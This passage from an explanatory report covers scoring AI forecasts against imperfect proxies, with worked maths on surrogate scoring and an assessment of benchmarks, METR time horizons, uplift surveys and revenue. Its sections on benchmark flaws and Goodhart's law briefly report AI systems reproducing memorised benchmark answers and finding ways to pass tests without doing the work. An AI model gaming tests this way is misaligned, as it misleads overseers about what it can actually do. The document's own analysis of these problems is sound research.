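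Even random mistakes have a systematic effect on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a clerk records one answer in ten wrongly, at random, so a and b are both 0.1. Someone who thinks yes has a 5% chance should then report 14%, and someone who thinks it has a 95% chance should report 86%. A mistake turns a true no into a yes, so when most answers are no, most mistakes are false yeses. False yeses and false noes cancel out only if (1 − p)a equals pb.

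Resolution errors matter most for rare events. Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance of happening, and the resolver misses 2% of real accidents and wrongly records one in 2% of the cases where none happened. The resolver will then record an accident about 3% of the time, and about two-thirds of the recorded accidents will not have happened.

### A score that corrects for the errors

If the organisers know a and b, they can correct the score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) describes a method adapted from research on training machine-learning systems with mislabelled data.

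Let S₁ be the ordinary penalty for a forecast if the target is yes, and S₀ the penalty if it is no. The organisers need two new penalties, R₁ for when the proxy reads yes and R₀ for when it reads no. These should average out to the ordinary penalty, whatever the truth is:

- If the target is yes: (1 − b)R₁ + bR₀ = S₁
- If the target is no: aR₁ + (1 − a)R₀ = S₀

Solving the two equations gives

R₁ = ((1 − a)S₁ − bS₀) / (1 − a − b)

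R₀ = ((1 − b)S₀ − aS₁) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, the 20% forecast has ordinary Brier scores of 0.64 for a yes and 0.04 for a no. The corrected scores are 0.64 when the proxy is yes and (0.04 − 0.4 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.36 when it is no. The expected score is 0.52 × 0.64 − 0.48 × 0.36 = 0.16, the same as if someone had checked the target. The 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the forecaster who correctly said 20% again has the better expected score.

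A negative penalty compensates for unfair ones. When AI can't do a job, in 40% of cases a company still advertises a product that doesn't work, and the forecaster who said 20% receives a penalty of 0.64. In the other 60%, the forecaster receives a penalty of −0.36, which brings the average back to 0.04.

The correction works only on average, and it makes individual scores noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of a corrected score is

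r(1 − r)(S₁ − S₀)² / (1 − a − b)².

The denominator shrinks as a + b approaches 1. At exactly 1, the proxy is equally likely to read yes whether or not the target is true, so it contains no information and no correction can work. The table shows how many independent questions it would take for the 20% forecaster's expected lead over the 50% forecaster to reach two standard errors:

| a | b | Score of 20% forecast if proxy reads yes | If proxy reads no | Questions needed |
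|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 123 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.84 | −1.16 | About 1,100 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.34 | −2.66 | About 4,400 |

Few AI surveys include even 100 questions, let alone 100 independent ones, so the corrected score for a poor proxy is fair in principle but too noisy to use.

The correction also requires that forecasters know nothing that predicts the proxy's mistakes, apart from what they know about the target. Suppose half the jobs are in industries where companies advertise 80% of the products that don't work, and half in industries where they advertise none. The average is still 0.4, so the organisers use a = 0.4 throughout. A forecaster who puts the probability at 20% for every job, but knows which industries exaggerate, gets the best expected score by reporting 73% for jobs in those industries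 and 0% for the rest. If the organisers also know about the pattern, they could prevent this by using a separate value of a for each group.

### Where the error rates could come from

The most direct way to estimate a and b is to check the target itself in a sample of cases. Meteorologists face a similar problem, since pilots can misreport icing and spotters can misreport tornadoes. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* proposes estimating the error rates from "gold standard data, or expert opinion".

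In the example, organisers could estimate a by paying for some of the year-long trials. If AI fails in 50 of them, and companies had advertised products for 20 of those 50 jobs, the estimate is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.07. That uncertainty has a large effect on the best report. If the true value of a is 0.4, someone who believes 20% should report 31% when the organisers use 0.3, but 4% when they use 0.5. An estimate from past trials can also go out of date, for example if companies start to exaggerate more.

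However, the organisers may not need a precise figure to decide who did better. If the proxy gives yes for 52% of jobs and b is 0, the forecaster who always said 20% beats the one who always said 50% when a is above about 0.26. Publishing this threshold would show readers who disagree about a whether their disagreement affects the ranking.

If nobody checks the target, we cannot work out a single proxy's error rates from its readings. A proxy that reads yes 52% of the time could be the one in the example, a perfect measure of something that is true 52% of the time, or a measure with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 of something that is true 60% of the time.

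Several proxies together can reveal more. Liu and colleagues prove that three readings for each question are enough if the readings have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. Suppose three magazines each review whether AI can do a job, and each has the error rates in the example. Over many jobs, any one magazine will say yes 52% of the time, any two will both say yes 32.8% of the time, and all three will say yes 25.1% of the time. Only two sets of values fit these three figures:

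- AI can do 20% of the jobs, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.
- AI can do 80% of the jobs, with a = 1 and b = 0.6.

The second set describes magazines that are more likely to report "yes" when the answer is no. Anyone who knows whether AI can do more than half of the jobs can tell which set is right.

Independence is much harder to guarantee. If two of the magazines copy the third, all three figures will be 52%, and the same formulas will give a = 0 and b = 0. Agreement counts as accuracy in these formulas, so three copies of one bad measure look perfect. Different tests of AI could have the same problem if a system can pass them all with the same trick.

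*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scoring for forecasts of whether published studies would replicate, including studies that nobody would ever repeat. According to the paper, the remaining challenge is to find a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known. It estimates those rates from the participants' own forecasts, which is a form of scoring people against each other.

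Expert opinion is the last resort for estimating a. An expert who says that a is 0.4 is making a forecast about the proxy, and nobody can score that forecast either unless someone checks the target.

### Numerical forecasts and Patton's condition

For forecasts of a number, random error in the proxy can be harmless if the organisers choose the right score. The best-known result comes from finance and concerns forecasts of volatility, which is how much a share's price tends to vary. Nobody can observe a share's true variance on a given day, so researchers use proxies such as the square of that day's return. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) shows which scores still rank forecasters correctly.

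Let y be the target, z the proxy and I everything the forecasters knew when they answered. In Patton's case, I determines the true variance y, and the condition is

E[z | I] = y,

where E[z | I] is the expected value of z given I. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, use a more general version that allows the target itself to be uncertain:

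E[z | I] = E[y | I].

When this condition holds, squared error gives the same expected ranking on the proxy as on the target. Let m be the expected value of both. The expected squared error of a forecast x, scored on the proxy, is

(x − m)² + the variance of z given I.

The variance from a noisy proxy worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount, so it cancels out when the organisers compare two forecasters. However, squared errors measured against a noisy proxy are not comparable with those measured against a precise one.

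Many other scores fail even when the condition holds. Suppose an AI tool saves a firm exactly 100 hours of work a month. An audit finds 80 hours with probability 75% and 160 with probability 25%, so it is right on average. One forecaster predicts 100 hours and another predicts 80.

| Score | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, on the target | 0 | 20 |
| Expected absolute error, on the audit | 30 | 20 |
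| Squared error, on the target | 0 | 400 |
| Expected squared error, on the audit | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Absolute error favours the wrong forecaster because it rewards forecasting the median of the audit's results, which is 80. Squared error rewards forecasting the mean, which is 100, and keeps the gap between the forecasters at 400.

Changing the scale can undo this protection. If the organisers use squared error on the logarithm of the hours, the best forecast is about 95 hours, because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. Scoring revenue forecasts in logarithms has the same drawback when the revenue figures are noisy.

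The distortions in volatility forecasting can be large. Patton examined nine common scores and found that only two rewarded forecasting the true variance. When the proxy is the squared daily return and returns are normally distributed, absolute error rewards a forecast of less than half the true variance, while squared percentage error rewards a forecast of about three times the true variance. Better proxies reduce the distortion, and in a simple model, summing squared five-minute returns removes almost all of it.

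Infinitely many scores have this protection, but squared error is the only one that depends solely on the difference between forecast and outcome. Protected scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. When Patton compared two simple methods of forecasting the volatility of IBM shares, one did slightly better on squared error and the other did clearly better on another protected score. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, use such conflicts to challenge the practice of considering only protected scores. Their point is fair, because protection against noise doesn't show which score best reflects the purpose of the forecasts.

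### Quantiles, biased proxies and yes-or-no questions

Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that only forecasts of the mean can have this protection, so forecasts of medians and other quantiles lack it unless the proxy has the same distribution as the target. This is awkward for AI forecasting because surveys such as LEAP collect quantile forecasts.

Suppose the target has a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the proxy adds independent random error with the same standard deviation. The correct 25% and 75% quantiles for the target are 43.3 and 56.7, but 40.5 and 59.5 have the lowest expected quantile loss when forecasts are scored on the proxy. A forecaster whose confidence is right for the target therefore looks overconfident.

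*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise generally favours forecasts that are more spread out. It proposes adding the known distribution of the noise to each forecast before scoring it, which would widen the range of 43.3–56.7 to 40.5–59.5. Honest forecasting is then the best strategy again, but scores may still rank forecasters wrongly if their questions had different amounts of noise. Another option is to ask for an expected value as well as the quantiles, and to score the expected value with squared error.

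Patton's condition rules out any error that forecasters could have predicted, so a proxy can fail it even if it is right on average across all questions. Suppose companies' own tests overstate a quantity by 20 and independent tests understate it by 20. If there are equal numbers of each, the errors cancel out, but forecasters who know the pattern can still improve their scores by predicting the errors. Even in finance, where data is plentiful, Nagata and Oya (2012) doubt that the standard measure of volatility meets the condition, in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*.

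If a proxy is too high by a known amount, the organisers can subtract that amount. If they don't know about the bias, forecasts close to the biased value get better squared-error scores. With a true value of 100 and a proxy that averages 120, a forecast of 115 scores better on average than a forecast of 100.

The same idea explains the correction for yes-or-no questions. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that squared error against a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy's expected value equals the true probability. In the example, an advert coded as 1 or 0 fails this test because its expected value is 0.52 and the true probability is 0.20. But the organisers can rescale each reading z to (z − a) / (1 − a − b), which makes a yes worth 1 and a no worth −0.67. The expected value is then 0.52 × 1 − 0.48 × 0.67 = 0.20. Squared error against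 these rescaled readings gives the same gaps between forecasters as the corrected Brier score.

Meeting the condition preserves only the expected ranking, so it still takes more questions to show who is better when the proxy is noisier. Hoga and Dimitriadis illustrate this with forecasts of US economic growth, which nobody can measure exactly. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be better than those made a year ahead, and the researchers found stronger evidence of this when they used a more precise estimate of growth.

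### Separating the target, the proxy and the link

A forecaster who gives one number may be answering any of three questions: how likely the target is, what the proxy will show, or how closely the two are linked. Organisers can separate these by asking for three probabilities:

- the chance that the proxy will read yes (r)
- the chance that the target is true if the proxy reads yes (u)
- the chance that the target is true if the proxy reads no (v).

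The overall probability of the target is then ru + (1 − r)v. The answers also reveal the error rates that each forecaster has in mind, since a = r(1 − u) / (1 − p) and b = (1 − r)v / p. Here are the answers of three invented forecasters to the question about office jobs:

| | Carla | Dan | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reads yes | 52% | 52% | 24% |
| Target is true if proxy reads yes | 38% | 90% | 83% |
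| Target is true if proxy reads no | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Target is true overall | 20% | 52% | 20% |
| Implied a | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Implied b | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Carla and Dan will always get the same score on the proxy, although Dan thinks the target is more than twice as likely as Carla does. Carla and Erin agree about the target but will get different scores, because Carla expects far more misleading adverts. If a company advertises a product, Erin will score worse than Carla, but this won't show that Erin was wrong about what AI can do.

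The proxy's result can widen a disagreement about the target. Before the result, Carla and Dan are about 32 percentage points apart on the target. If the proxy resolves yes, Carla moves to 38% and Dan to 90%, which widens the gap to about 52 points. Their forecasts of the proxy were identical, so someone who saw only those forecasts would have expected them to agree on the target.

The conditional forecasts show the link but don't test it. Once the proxy resolves yes, the organisers can score r and discard v, but scoring u requires knowing whether AI can do the job. They could check whether Dan still says 90% after seeing the advert, but this would show only that he is consistent. If forecasters know that nobody will score u, they have little reason to think carefully about it or to report it honestly.

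Random checks would help with both problems. The organisers could announce that they will run the year-long trial for a few jobs, chosen at random after everyone has answered, and score u or v on those. Forecasters can't tell which answers will count, so their best strategy is to answer honestly every time. If Carla is right about the link, her expected lead over Dan would reach two standard errors after about 15 independent trials of advertised products. Random checks can't help with a target that nobody can check at all, and u and v remain opinions in that case.

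## How well AI proxy measures track what they stand for

Researchers have begun to check some of the proxies used in AI forecasting against measures closer to what they stand for. They have shown code that had already passed a benchmark's tests to software maintainers, compared developers' impressions of AI with timed trials, and measured the same models on two sets of tasks. The errors they found are large and not all in the same direction.

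### Research and coding benchmarks

RE-Bench is a proxy for AI's ability to do AI research. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, above the expert solution's score of 1, but that does not mean AI could do an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI calls the benchmark's tasks "clean" because the system gets good feedback on its work and rarely has to manage several tasks at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and much more happening in parallel.

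Forecasters seem to allow for the gap between proxies and what they stand for. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed, and how certain test results would change their estimates. If AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median probability would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change their estimates little, because many of them already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027.

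SWE-bench Verified is used as a proxy for skill at software engineering. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system writes a fix, and a program checks it with tests the system has not seen. As Epoch AI points out, most of the problems are simple bugs in well-known projects, so the benchmark covers a small part of a software engineer's work.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

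These flaws affect how to interpret the AI Digest result, where the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would have scored 83.6%. To reach 88%, it would have had to pass at least 22 of the flawed problems too. The forecasters' overestimate of the benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that they were too optimistic about AI's coding ability.

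Systems pass some of the flawed problems anyway, probably because they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody knows the net effect. The Decoder, a news site, notes that OpenAI may also have a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals' models look better.

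OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. A question writer who had followed OpenAI's advice in February would still have been using a flawed proxy.

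### Would anyone use the code?

Projects can also reject code that passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of those, so METR reports the AI results relative to that figure.

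After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. They objected to poor style, to fixes that broke other code, and sometimes to fixes that did not solve the problem. In a small check of fixes that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

These figures roughly estimate how often the target is true when the proxy is positive (about 50%) and when it is negative (about 4%), which forecasters rarely know. At these rates, a benchmark score of 80.9% would correspond to fixes that maintainers would accept for about 41% of problems (0.809 × 50% + 0.191 × 4%).

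That conversion may already be out of date, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The AI systems also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what AI can do.

A constant gap between benchmark scores and acceptance would matter less for forecasts of growth than for forecasts of usefulness. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable code these systems wrote, but weak evidence that it overstated how fast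 they were improving.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a proxy for how much work AI can take over. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks as quickly as they can and takes an average of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs each model several times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

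p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be only 1.2 hours.

The curve has just two adjustable numbers, so failures on very easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. METR (2026) tested this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the added passes, because the curve fitted to the new data was steeper.

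The choice of tasks matters even more. Excluding the tasks METR has published would cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few RE-Bench problems among them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. A lead researcher on the original time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), says the true figure for Opus 4.5, estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours or 6.5. The official 95% interval ran from under two hours to over 20.

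These horizons also describe mainly software work. On visual computer tasks, METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR changed its task set in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the figures in this table, except those in the last row, which extends each trend by a year.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people at least 8 hours | 14 | 31 |
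| GPT-4 (March 2023), 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Opus 4.5's horizon, extrapolated one year | 22 hours | 37 hours |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper even though no model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers them an improvement. But a forecaster who extrapolated the old trend could be right about AI progress and still miss a result on the new scale by a wide margin.

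Both extrapolations also go beyond what METR can measure. The task set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Nearly all of Cotra's forecast range for the end of 2026, 15 to 40 hours, is above that limit.

When a task set no longer has enough hard tasks, a resolver may get a figure with a very wide error range, one from a replacement task set, or no figure. At one point METR had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, partly because each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. Question writers could treat every value above 16 hours, forecast or actual, as 16 hours. Forecasts of 24 and 200 hours would then get the same score, which is fair if the tasks cannot be used to distinguish horizons that long.

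### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on *uplift*, how many times faster people work with AI than without it. The easiest way to measure uplift is to ask people, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

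A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believes these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff surveys produced higher figures, which rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. But according to the AI Futures Project, the 1.25 is a median from people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the rise may come from the change in method. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

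Counting output avoids relying on opinions, but the result depends on what researchers count. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180%, each release involved, on average, more than twice as much of it as before. Developers may have been making larger releases, or writing more code that they never used.

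Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much AI raises the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from how much code they produce, using assumptions that some METR colleagues reject. A commenter on Kwa's post explains why this is hard. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, every project needs both kinds of work, and AI speeds up only the coding, then even instant coding would let them complete only twice as many projects. If their code output rises much more than that, either AI is also helping with the other work or the extra code is less valuable.

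### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at this target came in November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

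The models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, but this figure doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that judgement, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. A resolver could easily settle a question about what METR would conclude, but outsiders cannot properly check whether METR was right. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

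A yes-or-no question about whether AI had made Anthropic's research at least twice as fast would have been especially fragile. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The question would have resolved no on the public statement, and a forecaster who had said 90% would have received a terrible score for an error too small for anyone to measure.

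Readers also draw different conclusions from the same estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses a simple extrapolation and takes the estimate as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself. Someone who expects data or computing power to become a bottleneck could accept the estimate but reject that conclusion.

### Why nobody can observe the Automated Coder directly

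The AI Futures Project counts an AI as an Automated Coder if a company would sooner give up its human software engineers than the AI. Cotra defines "parity" similarly, but for the company's whole technical staff. Both definitions are usefully based on real work rather than a test, but no company is likely to try both options and compare them. A resolver could interview engineering managers or look at hiring, but a company might keep its engineers for many reasons after it stops needing them.

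Forecasters therefore have to choose a measurable quantity and decide what value corresponds to an Automated Coder. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters still considered METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence, but they did not know how long a horizon would indicate an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. How quickly horizons will grow is just as uncertain. According to METR's list of limitations, changing one assumption about future growth can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

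By August 2026, the project preferred coding uplift, with time horizons and revenue as alternatives. In its simplest model, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate until total uplift reaches about 20. This takes d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)), where u is the present uplift and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The table shows how much the calculated time depends on whose measure of uplift is used.

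| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months to 20, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | 9 |

The first and last rows differ by two and a half years, a large spread but much smaller than the 22 years that depend on one assumption about time horizons. The forecasters' switch from time horizons to uplift therefore seems sensible. Uplift is harder to measure, so they lost some precision, but it has a clearer link to the target.

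All three methods gave similar dates, which the project found encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people estimated the parameters for each method and acknowledge that they could have been unconsciously biased.

### Revenue, declared risk levels and polls

Revenue is a proxy for how useful AI is, since customers pay for what they value. The figures come from selective company announcements or from leaks to journalists. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that prices are more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it, because open-source competitors keep them low. Growth rates are harder to interpret, because combined revenue growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold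 in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. If OpenAI had grown 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold every year from their levels at the end of 2024 ($5.5 billion and $0.9 billion), their combined revenue would have grown 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies set aside for customers.

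Company-declared risk levels are a proxy for how dangerous AI models are. The company writes the categories, runs or commissions the tests and announces the result, so forecasters must predict both what a model can do and what the company will be willing to admit. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench as well as high risk ratings. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, although the larger error on biological and chemical risks was underestimating how much AI could help non-experts. Outside reviewers can disagree with a declared level even if they think the risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models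 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Opinion polls are used as a proxy for public concern about AI. AI Digest used Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, which measures how AI ranks against people's other worries. Someone can be very worried about AI and still answer "the economy". Few respondents name AI, so changes are hard to detect. In a single poll of 1,000 people, 0.625% is about six respondents, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and it would take several polls to distinguish that share from the 0.4% of a year earlier. A survey with a direct question about AI would be more sensitive, but its wording would affect the answers more. Pollsters have no obvious stake in how an AI forecast resolves.

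### Tasks that are easy to specify

Forecasters' preference for questions with clear answers may make AI progress look faster than it is. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that the tasks in the January forecasts were included partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

Developers train models partly by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can grade, so they can also train on any task that a resolver can check automatically. The METR researcher who listed the limits of time horizons points out that to avoid overestimating AI, benchmark designers have to build graded tasks that are more realistic than those the AI companies have, which is difficult.

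Cotra's results by August fit this pattern. AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm the answer, and roughly on schedule in logistics, where someone has to deal with caterers and guests. Each area had only two tasks, so the results illustrate the pattern more than they test it. METR has stronger evidence that AI does worse on "messier" tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

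Organisers leave out many of the tasks on which AI improves slowly, which favours forecasters who expect fast progress. To reduce this bias, organisers could first list the jobs they care about, then choose some at random, and pay human judges where no automatic test exists.

However, not every measure of real use has lagged behind the benchmarks. The median AI Digest respondent, for example, underestimated revenue by far more than they did most benchmark scores. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effects on society, and that the effects are much harder to predict. Forecasters who judge the technology correctly can therefore still underestimate adoption in one area and overestimate it in another.

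### Measures that people try to improve

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Epoch AI reports that some people at AI companies have the job of raising SWE-bench scores, and that Anthropic often puts the benchmark first in its announcements. Even without cheating, a company that works hard on small Python bugs will get better at fixing them, and its score will rise faster than its skill at software engineering in general.

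A few tasks can strongly affect some measures. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model's time horizon rises sharply if it gets the longest tasks right, whether by luck or overfitting (learning the particular tasks instead of the general skill). AI systems can also find ways to pass tests without doing the work. METR removed or rewrote some tasks that made this easy, and its staff check suspicious runs by hand.

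On Polymarket, people have bet money on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. These markets were resolved by the ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Voters may prefer a friendly, well-formatted answer to a more accurate one. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4.

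Testing many versions and publishing only the best raises a company's rating even if the versions are equally good. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of 27 will be about 10 points too high on average. In a close race, that could decide how the market resolves. Traders would then be forecasting how many versions each company tests, as well as how good its models are. If traders can recognise a model's style, they also have a reason to vote for the company they have bet on.

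### Why forecasters still need proxies

A biased proxy can still measure change well. METR's tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours, so misestimating one model's time horizon by a factor of two has little effect on the long-run trend. The researcher who warns against trusting any single horizon still stands by the original estimate that horizons doubled every six or seven months over the long run.

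If benchmarks tend to make AI look better than it is at real work, a low score is strong evidence that AI cannot yet do the work, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can. Proxies with different faults are useful together. Memorised answers can raise a coding benchmark score, but they don't make maintainers accept bad code, and a change in the mix of AI companies affects total revenue but not the results of a timed trial.

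Less familiar measures may work better than time horizons. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects that METR could plausibly tell whether next year's AI gives a tenfold uplift, but not whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours. If forecasters keep asking about time horizons because they have years of past data, nobody may be able to answer their questions, even if the questions are precise.

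### What would separate Lifland from Erdil

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil expect AGI at very different times, largely because they disagree about how far benchmark gains carry over to real work, a question that benchmark results alone can't settle.

Suppose both had given an 80% chance to a system reaching some high benchmark score. If it does, an onlooker should leave the odds between their views unchanged, because the result was equally likely under each:

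new odds = old odds × (80% / 80%).

Lifland could see the result as a step towards automating research, while Erdil could see it as another test that AI companies had learned to pass.

The AI Digest survey gives some evidence that how accurately people forecast benchmarks is unrelated to when they expect high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

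A better contest would ask about the link between a proxy and what it stands for. For example, organisers could ask Lifland and Erdil for the chance that, within a year of AI reaching 90% on a new coding benchmark, maintainers of randomly chosen projects will accept at least 80% of its first attempts. Someone with Lifland's view might say 60% and someone with Erdil's 10%. If it happened, the odds of Lifland's view being right rather than Erdil's would rise sixfold, and if it did not, they would fall by a factor of 2.25. Accepted code is still a proxy for AGI, but the two would be disagreeing about something the organisers could check.

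## Scoring forecasts that have no observable outcome

A resolver could settle a contest about accepted code within a few years. For many of the AI forecasts that people care about most, a resolver would have to wait for decades or could never check the answer:

- Some outcomes are far away. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.
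- Some disasters would leave nobody to keep score.
- Some forecasts depend on a policy that nobody adopts. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe under a ban on larger models, and no government imposes one, the resolver has to annul the question.
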